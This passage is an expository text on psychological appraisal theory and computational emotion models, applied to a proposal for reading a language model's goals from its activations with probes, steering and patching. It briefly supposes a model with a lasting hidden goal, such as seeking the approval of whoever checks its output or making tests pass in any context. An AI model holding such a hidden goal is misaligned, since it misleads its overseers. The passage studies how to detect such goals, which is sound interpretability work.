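# Reading a model's goals from its internal appraisals: goal relevance, goal congruence and coping potential

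## Appraisals, activations and probes

In psychology, an appraisal is an evaluation of an event in relation to a person's goals, beliefs and abilities. Suppose a new program fails a test an hour before its release. The programmer who promised customers it would be ready on time sees the failure as a setback. The tester, whose job is to find faults, sees it as a success. An accountant with no stake in the release hardly notices. All three may agree on every fact about the test, but they evaluate it differently because they want different things.

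An observer who knew the facts of a situation and could see how someone evaluated them, but not the person's goals, might infer those goals from the evaluations. For example, someone pleased by a failed test probably wants faults found. A proposal in artificial intelligence research applies this reasoning to language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If such a model internally computes something like an appraisal, a researcher might read it from the numbers inside the model and ask which goal would explain it. Researchers have tested the parts of this method separately, but the full inference remains a proposal. The appraisal variables come from psychology, and the tools for measuring them come from interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

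### Appraisal theory

The psychologist Magda Arnold gave the word "appraisal" its technical sense in 1960. According to Ellsworth and Scherer's *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* (2003), Arnold held that organisms constantly check whether something significant is present, whether it is beneficial or harmful, and how easily they can approach or avoid it. In 1966 Richard Lazarus divided appraisal into a primary appraisal of what a situation means for one's well-being and a secondary appraisal of one's ability to cope with it. During the 1980s several psychologists, mostly working independently, developed this outline into lists of variables. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth published a list in 1985 that included pleasantness, importance, certainty and human agency. Klaus Scherer arranged his variables into four successive checks, which the textbook page *Component Process Model (CPM; Scherer,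 2001)* lists as relevance, implications, coping potential and normative significance (whether the event fits one's own standards and those of one's group).

These theories try to explain why one event produces different emotions in different people. In *The Emotion Process*, Scherer and Moors (2019) describe a study that asked more than 3,000 working adults in different countries what they would feel if they overheard two friends saying unpleasant things about them at a party. Of these, 42.8% expected anger, 38.3% sadness, 14.2% good humour and 0.7% fear, and many named more than one emotion. The party was imaginary, so the figures describe what people expect to feel. The different answers also don't by themselves show that people have different goals, because someone who laughs may care little for the friendship or may believe that the friends were joking.

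That last possibility is why Smith and Lazarus, in *Emotion and Adaptation* (1990), separate knowledge from appraisal. Knowledge is a person's picture of what is happening, including who or what caused it. Appraisal evaluates that picture for its bearing on the person's well-being. In their theory, only appraisal produces emotion directly. Someone who knows that a test failed makes an appraisal when they judge that this ruins their morning. They also note a precedent for reasoning in the other direction, since writers use emotional reactions as clues to what their characters truly want.

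### Three variables and their rival names

Goal relevance is how much an event matters to a goal. The failed test is highly relevant to both the programmer and the tester, and irrelevant to the accountant. Relevance doesn't show whether the event helps or harms the goal. Ellsworth and Scherer suggest that relevance may grow with the number of goals an event affects, their priority, or both. For example, a threat to one's livelihood is more relevant than a threat to one's peace and quiet.

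Goal congruence is whether, and how much, an event helps or hinders a goal. The failure's congruence differs between the programmer and the tester. Congruence is less simple when a person has several goals. If the programmer also cares about the program's quality, the failure hinders one goal and helps another, and Ellsworth and Scherer consider it unclear whether people reduce such an event to a single overall value or waver between two.

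Congruence also differs from intrinsic pleasantness, which is mostly a property of the stimulus and does not depend on what the person is currently trying to do. A person's favourite music can obstruct their work on a difficult task and still be pleasant. Reading goals from evaluations requires separating the two, because only congruence carries information about the current goal.

Coping potential is the agent's estimate of its ability to influence an event or adjust to its consequences. Scherer divides it into control, power and adjustment. Control is whether anyone could influence the event, as people generally can with a colleague's behaviour but not with the weather. Power is whether the agent could do so, perhaps with help. Adjustment is how well the agent could live with the outcome, such as by giving up the goal or lowering its priority. A fault in the program may be easy to repair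 (high control) while the programmer lacks permission to change the code (low power) but could tolerate a release tomorrow quite well (high adjustment). Smith and Lazarus divide coping potential more coarsely into problem-focused coping potential, the ability to act on the situation, and emotion-focused coping potential, the ability to adjust to it psychologically. They distinguish both from future expectancy, the belief that things may get better or worse for any reason, including reasons unrelated to the agent.

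Two further theorists, Nico Frijda and Ira Roseman, use names of their own, and the vocabulary lines up roughly as follows.

| Variable | Smith and Lazarus | Scherer | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | motivational relevance | concern relevance | importance (Smith and Ellsworth); focality (Frijda) |
| Goal congruence | motivational congruence | goal conduciveness | motive consistency (Roseman); perceived obstacle (Smith and Ellsworth); desirability (some computational models) |
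| Coping potential | problem-focused and emotion-focused coping potential | control, power and adjustment | power (Roseman) |

The match is imperfect. Roseman, for example, has no separate variable for relevance. Researchers who built computational models worked on the further question of how to calculate such quantities from a goal.

### How the variables separate joy, anger, fear and sadness

Appraisal theorists predict that each emotion has a characteristic profile of values. Ellsworth and Scherer give simplified profiles for four emotions. The following table shows their rows on congruence, coping and certainty. "Open" means the profile doesn't specify a value.

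| Emotion | Goal congruence | Control | Power | Adjustment | Certainty of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | conducive | high | high | high | high |
| Anger | obstructive | high | high | high | very high |
| Fear | obstructive | open | very low | low | high |
| Sadness | obstructive | very low | very low | medium | very high |

Goal relevance is a precondition for all four emotions, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Without it, Smith and Lazarus expect indifference or passive tranquillity. Congruence distinguishes joy from anger, fear and sadness, and power distinguishes anger from fear and sadness. Ellsworth and Scherer write that when an aggressor blocks the way, the organism's comparison of its own power with the aggressor's is likely to decide between anger and fear, and so between fight and flight.

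Fear and sadness are harder to distinguish, since both combine an obstructed goal with very low power. A sad person judges that the outcome is practically certain and that nobody can change it. A frightened person faces a more urgent and slightly less certain outcome, and expects to adjust to it badly. So a programmer who can order a repair should be angry, one who can only wait to hear whether the release will go ahead should be afraid, and one who learns that the company has cancelled the product should be sad.

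Unlike Scherer, Smith and Lazarus leave coping potential out of their profile for anger, which consists of relevance, incongruence and someone else to blame. Anxiety, the nearest emotion to fear in their scheme, involves low or uncertain emotion-focused coping potential, while sadness involves low problem-focused coping potential and little hope of improvement. An observer who detects anger can infer from Scherer's profile that the person feels powerful, but not from Smith and Lazarus's.

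Most tests of how well appraisals predict emotions ask people to recall an emotional episode and rate how they appraised it, or to imagine a scenario and name the emotion they would feel. According to Ellsworth and Scherer's summary, statistical classifiers given the appraisal ratings identified the right emotion in about 40 to 50% of cases, which is useful but far from a reliable mapping from appraisals to emotions. The same person often reports both the appraisal and the emotion, which makes the reasoning partly circular, and answers to invented scenarios may reflect social stereotypes about who feels what. Stereotypes are a greater concern with language models, because a system trained on human writing could reproduce every convention about angry programmers without evaluating anything itself.

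### What appraisal theorists dispute

Theorists widely agree on a core set of variables that includes goal relevance, goal congruence, certainty, agency and coping potential, according to *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013). They disagree about whether to add novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, the type of goal, or compatibility with norms, and about which values a variable can take. Lazarus gave goal congruence two values, congruent and incongruent, while Scherer and Ellsworth treat it as a continuous scale. Scherer also holds that preliminary appraisal results arrive in a fixed order, which others find too restrictive.

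How appraisals are produced is also an open question. Lazarus (1991) contrasted deliberate, conscious appraisal with automatic processing outside awareness, and most theorists accept both. Moors and colleagues describe a rule-based mechanism, which computes an appraisal on the spot, and an associative one, which retrieves an appraisal stored from earlier encounters with the same kind of event. Some theorists add a third, built on unlearned links between sensations and responses. The difference between computing and retrieving matters for inferring goals from appraisals, because a newly computed appraisal depends on what the person wants now, whereas a retrieved one may reflect what the person wanted before.

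The deepest dispute is whether appraisals cause emotions or form part of them. On the causal view, a person first evaluates the situation and then feels the corresponding emotion. On the component view, which Ellsworth and Scherer present sympathetically, the experience of fear is partly the feeling of high attention, negative valence and doubt about one's ability to cope. The two views can both be true, because one component of an emotional episode can cause the others. Moors, in *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, defends a causal role for appraisal, but reports that strong objections have led some appraisal theorists to keep it only as a component. She finds their position puzzling, because if appraisal variables describe both the situation and the resulting feeling, some mental process must translate one into the other. She also concedes that the question will be hard to settle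 by experiment. Nobody can observe an appraisal directly, there is no agreed criterion for what counts as an emotion, and most appraisal theorists accept that emotional responses can have other causes, such as direct brain stimulation and imitation.

The proposal about language models can avoid much of this dispute because it requires an evaluation that depends on a goal, but not an emotion. The dispute becomes relevant again if a researcher infers an appraisal from signs of emotion. In a system that learned from human text, imitation is an obvious alternative cause of those signs.

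### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates a token's vector based on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a large model, the activation for one token at one layer is a vector of several thousand numbers, and individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name.

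A probe is a simple predictor that a researcher trains to read some quantity from these vectors. To look for goal congruence, the researcher might write a few thousand short scenarios and give each a score y, from −1 for an event that blocks the goal to +1 for one that serves it. The researcher then runs the model on every scenario and saves the activation vector x at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe predicts the score by the formula

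ŷ = w·x + b

Here ŷ is the predicted score, w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of the activation numbers, each multiplied by its weight. For example, with three activation numbers instead of thousands, if x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.3, 0.4, −0.2) and b = 0.1, then ŷ = 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is a mildly favourable score.

Researchers choose w and b to minimise the sum of the squared errors (y − ŷ)² over the training scenarios. They usually add a penalty on large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its examples, and they measure accuracy on scenarios kept out of training. For a yes-or-no label, they pass ŷ through a function that converts it into a probability. The weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the reading measures how far an activation lies along that direction.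 Researchers keep the probe linear because a more powerful predictor could work out goal congruence by itself from a description of the event and the goal, so its success would reveal little about what the model had already computed.

### Why accurate decoding is not enough

Even a very accurate linear probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. For example, when a model processes "The test failed", its activations may encode that the sentence has three words. A probe could recover that fact perfectly even if nothing the model does next depends on it.

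A probe can also succeed for reasons mostly unrelated to the quantity it is meant to detect. It has thousands of adjustable weights, which may be enough to memorise accidental patterns. Researchers measure this with control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels. They might, for example, toss a coin once for each word in the vocabulary, so that each word always has the same label. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

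A probe may also be detecting wording, since descriptions of blocked goals tend to contain words like "failed" and "unfortunately". A text-encoder baseline tests how well the label can be predicted from the text alone. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate and often smaller model that turns a passage into a vector summarising its content. If this probe predicts the label equally well, the original probe's success is no evidence of an evaluation peculiar to the model under study. If the original probe does better, that is some evidence of such an evaluation, though the larger model may only understand the passage better.

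Another useful check is to keep the event fixed and change the goal. A probe should give an unfavourable reading for "The test failed" when the agent in the scenario has to release the program, and a favourable one when the agent has to find faults. A probe that responds only to negative words would give the same reading in both cases.

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction v to the activations while the model is running. This replaces x with x + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. If a push towards "favourable" makes a model persist with its plan, and a push the other way makes it change course, the direction has a causal influence on behaviour. But a strong enough push along almost any direction disturbs a model's output, so the result means little without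 a comparison with random directions of the same length. Steering may also put the model into a state that it never reaches on its own.

Activation patching avoids that last difficulty by using activations that the model did produce. The researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as whether the test passed or failed, copies the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output shifts towards that of the first. If it does, the activations at that point help determine the output. But patching copies every difference between the two runs at that point, including the fact that the test passed, so a shift in output does not show whether the appraisal or the fact being appraised caused it.

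### Four senses of "the model's goal"

Even if a probe passes all these tests and an intervention on its direction changes behaviour, the researcher still has to say whose goal, or what kind of goal, the evaluation refers to. Ellsworth and Scherer find no consensus among psychologists on how to distinguish a drive, a need, a motive, a concern and a goal; some use "goal" for any motivational influence, others only for an end state that a person has in mind. For language models, "goal" has at least four meanings.

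The goal stated in the prompt is the task a user or company gives the model, such as "get this program released by noon". A new prompt can replace it immediately.

The persona's goal is that of the character the model is playing. In ordinary use, the character is an assistant that aims to be helpful, but in a story it may be a saboteur who is delighted when the test fails.

The training objective is the quantity that developers used to adjust the model's weights. This is accuracy at predicting the next token and then, in most current systems, scores from human or automatic graders. The objective describes how the model was trained, and the trained model need not represent it, let alone pursue it.

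A lasting goal is one that the model pursues across contexts, whatever the prompt asks and whichever character it plays. For example, a model would have a lasting goal if it sought the approval of whoever was checking its output in programming, conversation and fiction, even when its instructions called for something else. This kind of goal matters most for safety and is the hardest to establish.

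A single reading of the activations is not enough to distinguish the four possibilities. If the activations represent a failed test as unfavourable, the prompt may have asked for a release, the assistant character may have the goal of pleasing its user, graders may have rewarded passing tests during training, or the model may have the goal of making tests pass in any context. Changing the prompt while keeping the event the same can show whether the evaluation depends on the stated task, and changing the character can show whether it depends on the persona. Evidence for a lasting goal would require an evaluation that stays the same through such changes.

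Even then, researchers may be tempted to invent a goal to suit each reading. Ellsworth and Scherer warn psychologists against proposing a new need for every emotion that the existing needs cannot explain, a habit that discredited William McDougall's theory of instincts. Likewise, a goal that a researcher infers from some of a model's evaluations should predict others that the researcher has not yet looked at.

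## How a goal determines appraisals: computational models

Inferring a goal from appraisals requires a rule for predicting which appraisals a goal would produce. Appraisal theorists hold that an obstructed goal leads to an unfavourable appraisal, but they rarely specify how to calculate how unfavourable it is, or what information the calculation needs. Marsella, Gratch and Petta point out in *Computational Models of Emotion* that anyone who turns a theory into a working program has to fill such gaps. For example, many theories treat blame as a variable without describing how a person works out who is to blame, so a programmer has to specify that procedure.

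Some of these programs evaluate events against an explicit plan. Others use reinforcement learning, in which an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) learns from numerical rewards.

### EMA: appraising a plan

Marsella and Gratch (2009) describe *EMA* (short for "emotion and adaptation"), a model based on Smith and Lazarus's theory. An EMA agent maintains what they call a causal interpretation, a structured record of past events, the present situation and possible futures. The record contains propositions, such as "I am injured", actions with their preconditions and effects, and links showing which effects make another action possible or block it. Future events have probabilities, and the agent marks which actions it intends to carry out. A proposition can also have a utility, a number for how much the agent wants or dislikes it. These utilities represent the agent's goals in the model.

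EMA then computes a set of appraisal variables for each proposition:

- Relevance: whether the proposition has a non-zero utility, or could causally affect something that does.
- Desirability: whether it advances or inhibits something with utility, and by how much.
- Likelihood: how probable it is, with 1 for something that has already happened.
- Causal attribution: which agent deserves the credit or blame, given who acted, what they intended and foresaw, and whether anyone coerced them.
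- Controllability: whether some action available to the agent could bring the outcome about or block it.

Two further variables are expectedness, which is low when no known action could have caused the event, and changeability, which depends on whether anyone or anything else could reverse the outcome. Simple rules then map patterns of values to emotion labels. For instance, an undesirable event produces fear if it is still uncertain and sadness if it is certain. The strength of a threat is its likelihood multiplied by the utility at stake.

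Marsella and Gratch illustrate the process by simulating an accident in their laboratory. They were filming two actors when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, an actor holding an umbrella looked surprised and then afraid, backed away, raised the umbrella as if to strike, relaxed, and moved to help the bird.

1. The agent hears a sound that no known action could have caused. Low expectedness produces surprise, and the agent turns and sees the bird approaching.
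2. The agent infers that the bird may attack. Injury has a large negative utility, so the possible injury is relevant and undesirable. Hitting the bird with the umbrella could prevent it, but the bird is too close for a good swing. Controllability is therefore low, which produces fear, and the agent runs.
3. Running away happens to put enough distance between them for a swing. The possible injury is as undesirable as before but more controllable, and fear gives way to anger.
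4. The agent plans to raise the umbrella and strike. The prospect of success produces hope.
5. The bird gets caught in the other actor's hair. The probability of an attack drops to zero, so the threat to the agent becomes negligible. An injury to the bird also has negative utility for this agent, and the agent goes to help.

Different utilities would have produced different appraisals of the same events. If the agent had attached no utility to the bird's injury and had not represented the bird's preferences, EMA would have classed the injury as irrelevant and computed nothing further about it. The bird's capture would have produced joy in an agent whose job was to catch pigeons.

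The simulation also mislabels the agent's reaction to the injured bird at the end as anger, when the actor seemed to feel something closer to empathy. Marsella and Gratch chose the propositions, utilities and timings after studying the video. The example therefore shows only that EMA can generate such a sequence, not that people generate it in the same way.

### Does appraisal follow a fixed order?

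Scherer's fixed sequence of four checks could also explain the same 2.6 seconds. He argues that the order saves effort, since extensive processing is worthwhile only for an event already found to be relevant, and people can't judge their ability to cope until they know what they have to cope with. Marsella and Gratch show that his sequence fits the video quite well. Surprise would correspond to the relevance check, fear to the check on implications, the raised umbrella to coping potential, and concern for the bird to normative significance.

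They agree that appraisals often appear in roughly this order but deny that the order is fixed. EMA runs all the checks at the same time on whatever the causal interpretation contains. Controllability rose late in the pigeon episode because the agent reached striking distance late.

This explanation depends on separating appraisal from inference. Inference builds the causal interpretation, which can be slow, and appraisal quickly evaluates the result. Suppose an employee takes a week to work out that a reorganisation will abolish their job. On this view, the week is spent on inference, and appraisal follows almost instantly. A single appraisal process can then account for both immediate and delayed emotions, which other theorists explain with separate fast and slow forms of appraisal. Marsella and Gratch consider their design simpler, but they concede that any model with several interacting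 processes, including theirs, is difficult to falsify. A modeller can fit the time course of almost any episode by changing the assumptions about how the processes interact.

The separation helps with inferring goals because it distinguishes two reasons why appraisals can differ. If two EMA agents agree about the facts, the causal links and the probabilities, any remaining difference in appraisal must come from their utilities. Two agents that want the same thing can also appraise an event differently if one has worked out more of the consequences.

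### From a goal to q-values

Programmers have to write an EMA agent's knowledge by hand, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (*Emotion in reinforcement learning agents and robots*, 2018) found 52 papers that combined reinforcement-learning agents with emotion.

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a situation, called a state s, takes an action a and then receives a number, called a reward r. A programmer can express a goal by giving a positive reward when the agent reaches the goal state and zero everywhere else. Most agents discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if the agent obtains it with its next action, 0.9 with the second action, and 0.81 with the third.

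The q-value q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. A goal therefore gives value to actions that the agent takes long before reaching the goal. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a turn that leads towards the exit has a higher q-value than one that leads to a dead end.

The agent learns these values by correcting its own predictions. After taking action a and arriving in a new state s′, it computes the prediction error:

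Δ = α[r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

The first two terms inside the brackets are the reward the agent has just received and the discounted value of the best action now available. Their sum is a new estimate of how good the action was, and the last term is the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves its estimate towards the new one. Δ is positive when the outcome is better than the agent expected and negative when it is worse.

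Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposed that all emotions are manifestations of this kind of error assessment. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea into formulas for several of Scherer's checks:

- Relevance is proportional to |Δ|, the size of the prediction error regardless of its sign.
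- Congruence is Δ, limited to the range from −1 to 1 and then rescaled: 0.5Δ + 0.5. A value of 0 means that the event is highly obstructive, 0.5 that it is neutral, and 1 that it is highly favourable.
- Power is proportional to the mean of the q-values in the new state minus the lowest of them. If all the available actions are equally good, or there is only one, power is zero.

They add suddenness, which is high when the agent has rarely seen the new state follow the old one. These definitions work for any task a programmer can describe with states, actions and rewards. They don't cover all of coping potential, however, because none of them corresponds to adjustment, the ability to live with an outcome.

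### A locked door

For example, a robot is taking a step along a corridor when the door at the far end locks. The step itself earns no reward, and we set α = 1 and γ = 0.9.

Under goal A, the robot has to deliver a parcel to the room behind the door. Before the door locked, the step had a q-value of 0.8. Now the robot can take a longer route, worth 0.5, wait for somebody to open the door, worth 0.2, or try the handle, also worth 0.2. The prediction error is

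Δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.35

Relevance is therefore 0.35 if the constant of proportionality is 1. Congruence is 0.5 × (−0.35) + 0.5 = 0.325, which is moderately obstructive. The mean of the three new q-values is 0.3 and the lowest is 0.2, so power is 0.1.

Under goal B, the robot has to recharge at a socket in the corridor. The step had a q-value of 0.9, and it brings the robot to the socket, where plugging in is worth 1.0. The prediction error is

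Δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.9 = 0

| | Goal A: deliver the parcel | Goal B: recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Old q-value of the step | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Best new q-value | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Prediction error Δ | −0.35 | 0 |
| Relevance | 0.35 | 0 |
| Congruence | 0.325 | 0.5 |

Under goal B, the best available value rises from 0.9 to 1.0 only because the robot is one step closer to its reward, as it expected. The locked door may still be sudden for this robot, since suddenness depends on how often doors lock and not on the robot's goal.

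The example also shows that the formulas derive relevance and congruence from a single number. As long as Δ stays between −1 and 1, relevance is twice the distance of congruence from 0.5. Psychologists treat the two variables as separate because an event can matter for several goals at once. The programmer described earlier wants both an on-time release and a program without faults. If the failed test lowers the expected reward from the first goal by 0.4 and raises the expected reward from the second by 0.4, the total prediction error is zero, and the formula classes the failure as irrelevant even though it affects both goals. EMA avoids this problem because it appraises each consequence separately.

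### Comparing the formulas with human judgements

To test their model, Zhang and colleagues wrote 11 short stories about people using technology, each meant to evoke one emotion. In the fear story, a student who knows little about computers is taking an important online exam when the page stops loading. They translated each story into a small reinforcement-learning problem. Here, the usual path leads to a reward of 10, but 20% of the time the agent enters a problem state where the only action leads to a penalty of 10. They trained an agent on each problem and calculated its appraisals at the critical moment. For the fear story, suddenness was 0.8, relevance 1, congruence 0 and power 0.

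A classifier then converted these numbers into emotions. Zhang and colleagues trained it on artificial examples generated from Scherer's published profiles, without using the participants' ratings as training labels. But they adjusted its sensitivity so that it picked out the intended emotion about as precisely as people did.

In the first experiment, 42 people read seven stories and rated how strongly the main character would feel each of seven emotions. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.65). Both the people and the model tended to rate all the positive emotions highly for pleasant stories and all the negative ones highly for unpleasant stories. In the second experiment, 30 new participants had to match each story with a single emotion, and R² rose to 0.92.

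The third experiment was a harder test, using four stories about an online exam that goes wrong. The stories differed mainly in how sudden the problem was and whether the student had any power over it. For example, a new student facing a sudden failure should feel despair, while an experienced one who knows how to report the fault and get another chance should feel rage. The model accounted for only 29% of the variation when people rated the emotions freely, and for 62% when they had to match each story with one emotion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 29% figure to the similarity of the ratings, which left little variation to explain. They report a sample of 34 people in their summary table but 29 in their text.

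These results support the idea that a few appraisal variables can distinguish the emotions that people attribute to others, but they are much weaker evidence for the particular formulas. In nine of the 11 stories, the model's relevance was exactly 1 and its congruence exactly 0 or 1, so any formula that gave extreme values to important events would have fitted about as well. The researchers also wrote the stories and the learning problems with the intended appraisals in mind, and they never kept an event fixed while changing the character's goal, as the locked-door example does. In a follow-up, *Simulating Emotions With an Integrated Computational Model of Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hilpert and colleagues (2024) replaced the single critical moment with a continuous simulation and predicted people's happiness, boredom and irritation as they used an interactive system.

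### Appraisal-like signals from an evolutionary search

In all the models so far, researchers built in the appraisals. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked whether anything like appraisals would emerge from a search for the information that helps an agent most. Their agents hunted prey in small grid worlds and could perceive only part of their surroundings. Each agent learned from its own reward function, a formula that could combine quantities such as the number of visits to a state, the value of an action or the estimated distance to a goal. The researchers searched for better formulas using genetic programming, which repeatedly keeps the formulas whose agents catch the most prey and creates new ones by mutating and recombining them.

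Five useful signals emerged:

- an estimate of the external reward for an action
- the action's long-term value
- its advantage, meaning how good it is compared with the best action available
- the predictability of the next state
- the novelty of the current state

To see whether these signals were useful elsewhere, Sequeira and colleagues gave combinations of them to agents in larger environments based on Pac-Man. The agents did better with the signals than with the external reward alone.

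The researchers then compared the signals with the main appraisal dimensions that Ellsworth and Scherer list, and found that several had similar properties. Value and advantage are also close to the quantities in Zhang and colleagues' formulas, since both depend on q-values. This is some evidence that appraisal-like information is useful to an agent with limited perception, and so that training might favour it. But the search could only combine ingredients the researchers supplied, several of which already resembled appraisals, and they made the comparison with psychology afterwards. The signals were also terms in a reward function, so the result doesn't show whether a neural network would come to represent them internally.

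### A disaster that everyone expects

Suppose an agent has long known that it will be shut down, that it will lose 10 points when this happens, and that nothing can prevent it. At the last step before the shutdown, its old estimate is already −9, which is −10 discounted by one step. The prediction error is 0.9 × (−10) − (−9) = 0, so relevance is 0 and congruence is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' model produces the same two values for their boredom story, in which a man copies website data into a spreadsheet for weeks.

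The more an agent expects a bad outcome, the smaller its prediction error when that outcome occurs. Take a gamble that ends in either +10 or −10, and let p be the probability of the bad outcome. Ignoring discounting, the agent expects 10 − 20p, so when the bad outcome occurs, the prediction error is −20(1 − p). Although the loss is equally bad in each case, the error is −16 if the agent thought it had a 20% chance, −2 if it thought 90%, and 0 if it was certain.

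One of Zhang and colleagues' stories includes a foreseen loss. Jim has played an online game for years and made many friends there, and he knows that it will soon shut down. Their model gives this story a relevance of 1, as it should, but this is because they introduced the penalty for the shutdown only in the last ten training sessions, so the agent's estimates presumably did not yet reflect it. With enough further training, the prediction error and the relevance would both disappear, even though Jim would still care about his friends as much as ever.

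Δ is better understood as a measure of news about the goal than as a measure of relevance, because a predictable event can matter enormously to a goal. Δ can reasonably be defended as a measure of emotional reaction, since the bad news did produce a large prediction error when it first arrived, and people get used to what they expect. *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) models joy and distress as prediction errors partly because both the errors and the emotions fade with repetition.

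An alternative is to use the value of the state itself, meaning the total future reward the agent expects from it. The 2014 paper models hope and fear this way. The value of the doomed state stays low however long the agent has known about the shutdown. But value has no natural zero. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 10 to the value of every state without changing which actions are best. A state's value can therefore change from −5 to +5 although nothing about the agent's situation relative to its goal has changed. This shift doesn't affect prediction errors, so their sign has a clearer meaning.

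Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, model affect by comparing the present situation directly with the goal. The group includes Moors, as well as Broekens, who also worked on the prediction-error formulas. They argue that researchers have often labelled numerical error signals as emotions without adequate psychological grounds. In their model, an unmet goal produces negative affect (unpleasant feeling) equal to the goal's importance multiplied by the distance from it. This part of the calculation doesn't include expectations, so foreseeing a failure doesn't reduce the negative affect it produces.

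Hilpert and colleagues demonstrate their model with an agent that wants to throw a six with a die. The goal has an importance of 1, and the agent starts 5 units away from it, so its affect is −5. When the agent learns that it can throw the die, the one-in-six chance of success raises its affect to about −4.83. Throwing a six raises it to +1, and any other number returns it to −5. In a second version, where distance depends on the number thrown, a five gives −1 and a one gives −5. The model solves the problem of the expected disaster, but this simple version is oddly asymmetric. Failure can be five times as bad as success is good, because only failure depends on distance. They describe their functions as simple defaults and have so far tested them only in simulations.

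EMA also handles the case of a certain and undesirable shutdown. Its measure of relevance depends on utility, not surprise, so the shutdown is relevant and produces sadness.

### Power without a good option

The formula for power compares the average option with the worst one, so it doesn't measure whether any option is good. If a robot's three options have q-values of −0.4, −0.4 and −1, its power is 0.4, four times that of the delivery robot at the locked door. Yet all three options lead to a loss, while the delivery robot has a decent alternative route.

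The formula also gives an agent a higher power score for having terrible options. Suppose the delivery robot could also ram the door, which would destroy the parcel and has a q-value of −1. The mean of the four q-values is now −0.025 and the lowest is −1, so power rises from 0.1 to 0.975, even though the robot's best option is unchanged. Conversely, an expert who knows the one action out of ten that will repair a fault has a power of only 0.1 if that action is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0.

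These problems hardly arise in Zhang and colleagues' stories, because the powerless characters have only one action and the powerful ones have two. In richer environments, the score would depend heavily on how many useless or harmful actions the programmer happened to include.

Hilpert and colleagues instead use the best option, so the affect from choosing an action equals the probability that the best action will achieve the goal, multiplied by the goal's importance. In their second task, an agent walks down a corridor and has a 90% chance of avoiding a trap at each step. With five steps left, its chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and this rises to 0.9 before the last step. This measure ignores harmful alternatives, but the corridor agent has only one action, so Zhang and colleagues' formula would give it no power at all. The 0.59 is closer to Smith and Lazarus's future expectancy,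 the belief that things will turn out well for whatever reason.

EMA's controllability comes closer to coping potential, because it depends on whether the agent's own actions could change the outcome. A similar measure based on q-values would subtract the value of doing nothing from the value of the best action. For the delivery robot, if waiting counts as doing nothing, this is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the option of ramming the door doesn't affect the result. An agent with only bad options could still score high if one of them was much less bad than waiting, which seems right for a measure of influence over an event. Adjustment covers whether the outcome would be tolerable.

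Other researchers define the same variables with little reference to plans or prediction errors. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calculates both relevance and congruence from the agent's distance to its goal in a grid world, so both rise as the agent gets closer. If a door locked just in front of the agent, neither number would change. Coping potential is the share of threats outside the agent's view, so the agent can increase it by turning around.

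Even so, this signal had a strong effect on behaviour. Prasad penalised agents for low coping potential and gave them a choice between a valuable goal beside lava and a less valuable one with a safe approach. Ordinary agents chose the risky goal 73% of the time, and those with the strongest penalty never did. When Prasad shuffled the appraisals so that the penalties were just as large but no longer matched the agent's situation, the avoidance almost disappeared. The agents were therefore responding to the signal's content, but that content was whether a threat was in view, and an agent may be able to deal with a threat it sees.

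## From appraisals back to goals: the argument and its premises

Computational models of appraisal work from a goal to the appraisals it produces. Reading a language model's goal from its activations requires the opposite inference, which rests on five premises:

1. A model that pursues a goal computes evaluations of events in relation to that goal.
2. Researchers can decode these evaluations from the model's activations.
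3. Researchers can recognise them as evaluations without already knowing the goal.
4. The evaluations belong to the agent whose goal the researchers want to know, and not to someone else the model is representing.
5. The evaluations narrow down the possible goals.

If any of the five premises is false of a particular model, the inference fails for that model. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

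Psychologists have studied a similar inference in people, who work from faces and words instead of activations.

### How people infer goals from emotions

In appraisal theory, an event and a person's mental state together produce an emotion. In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014) use the term "reverse appraisal" for when an observer infers the mental state from the event and the emotion. They tested it with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

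Forty participants played 25 rounds against a computer character named Ethan, who always defected first and then copied the participant's previous move. With some participants, his face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them, and with others it showed the reverse. Participants cooperated in 45% of rounds when Ethan seemed pleased by cooperation, and in 24% when he seemed pleased by exploiting them.

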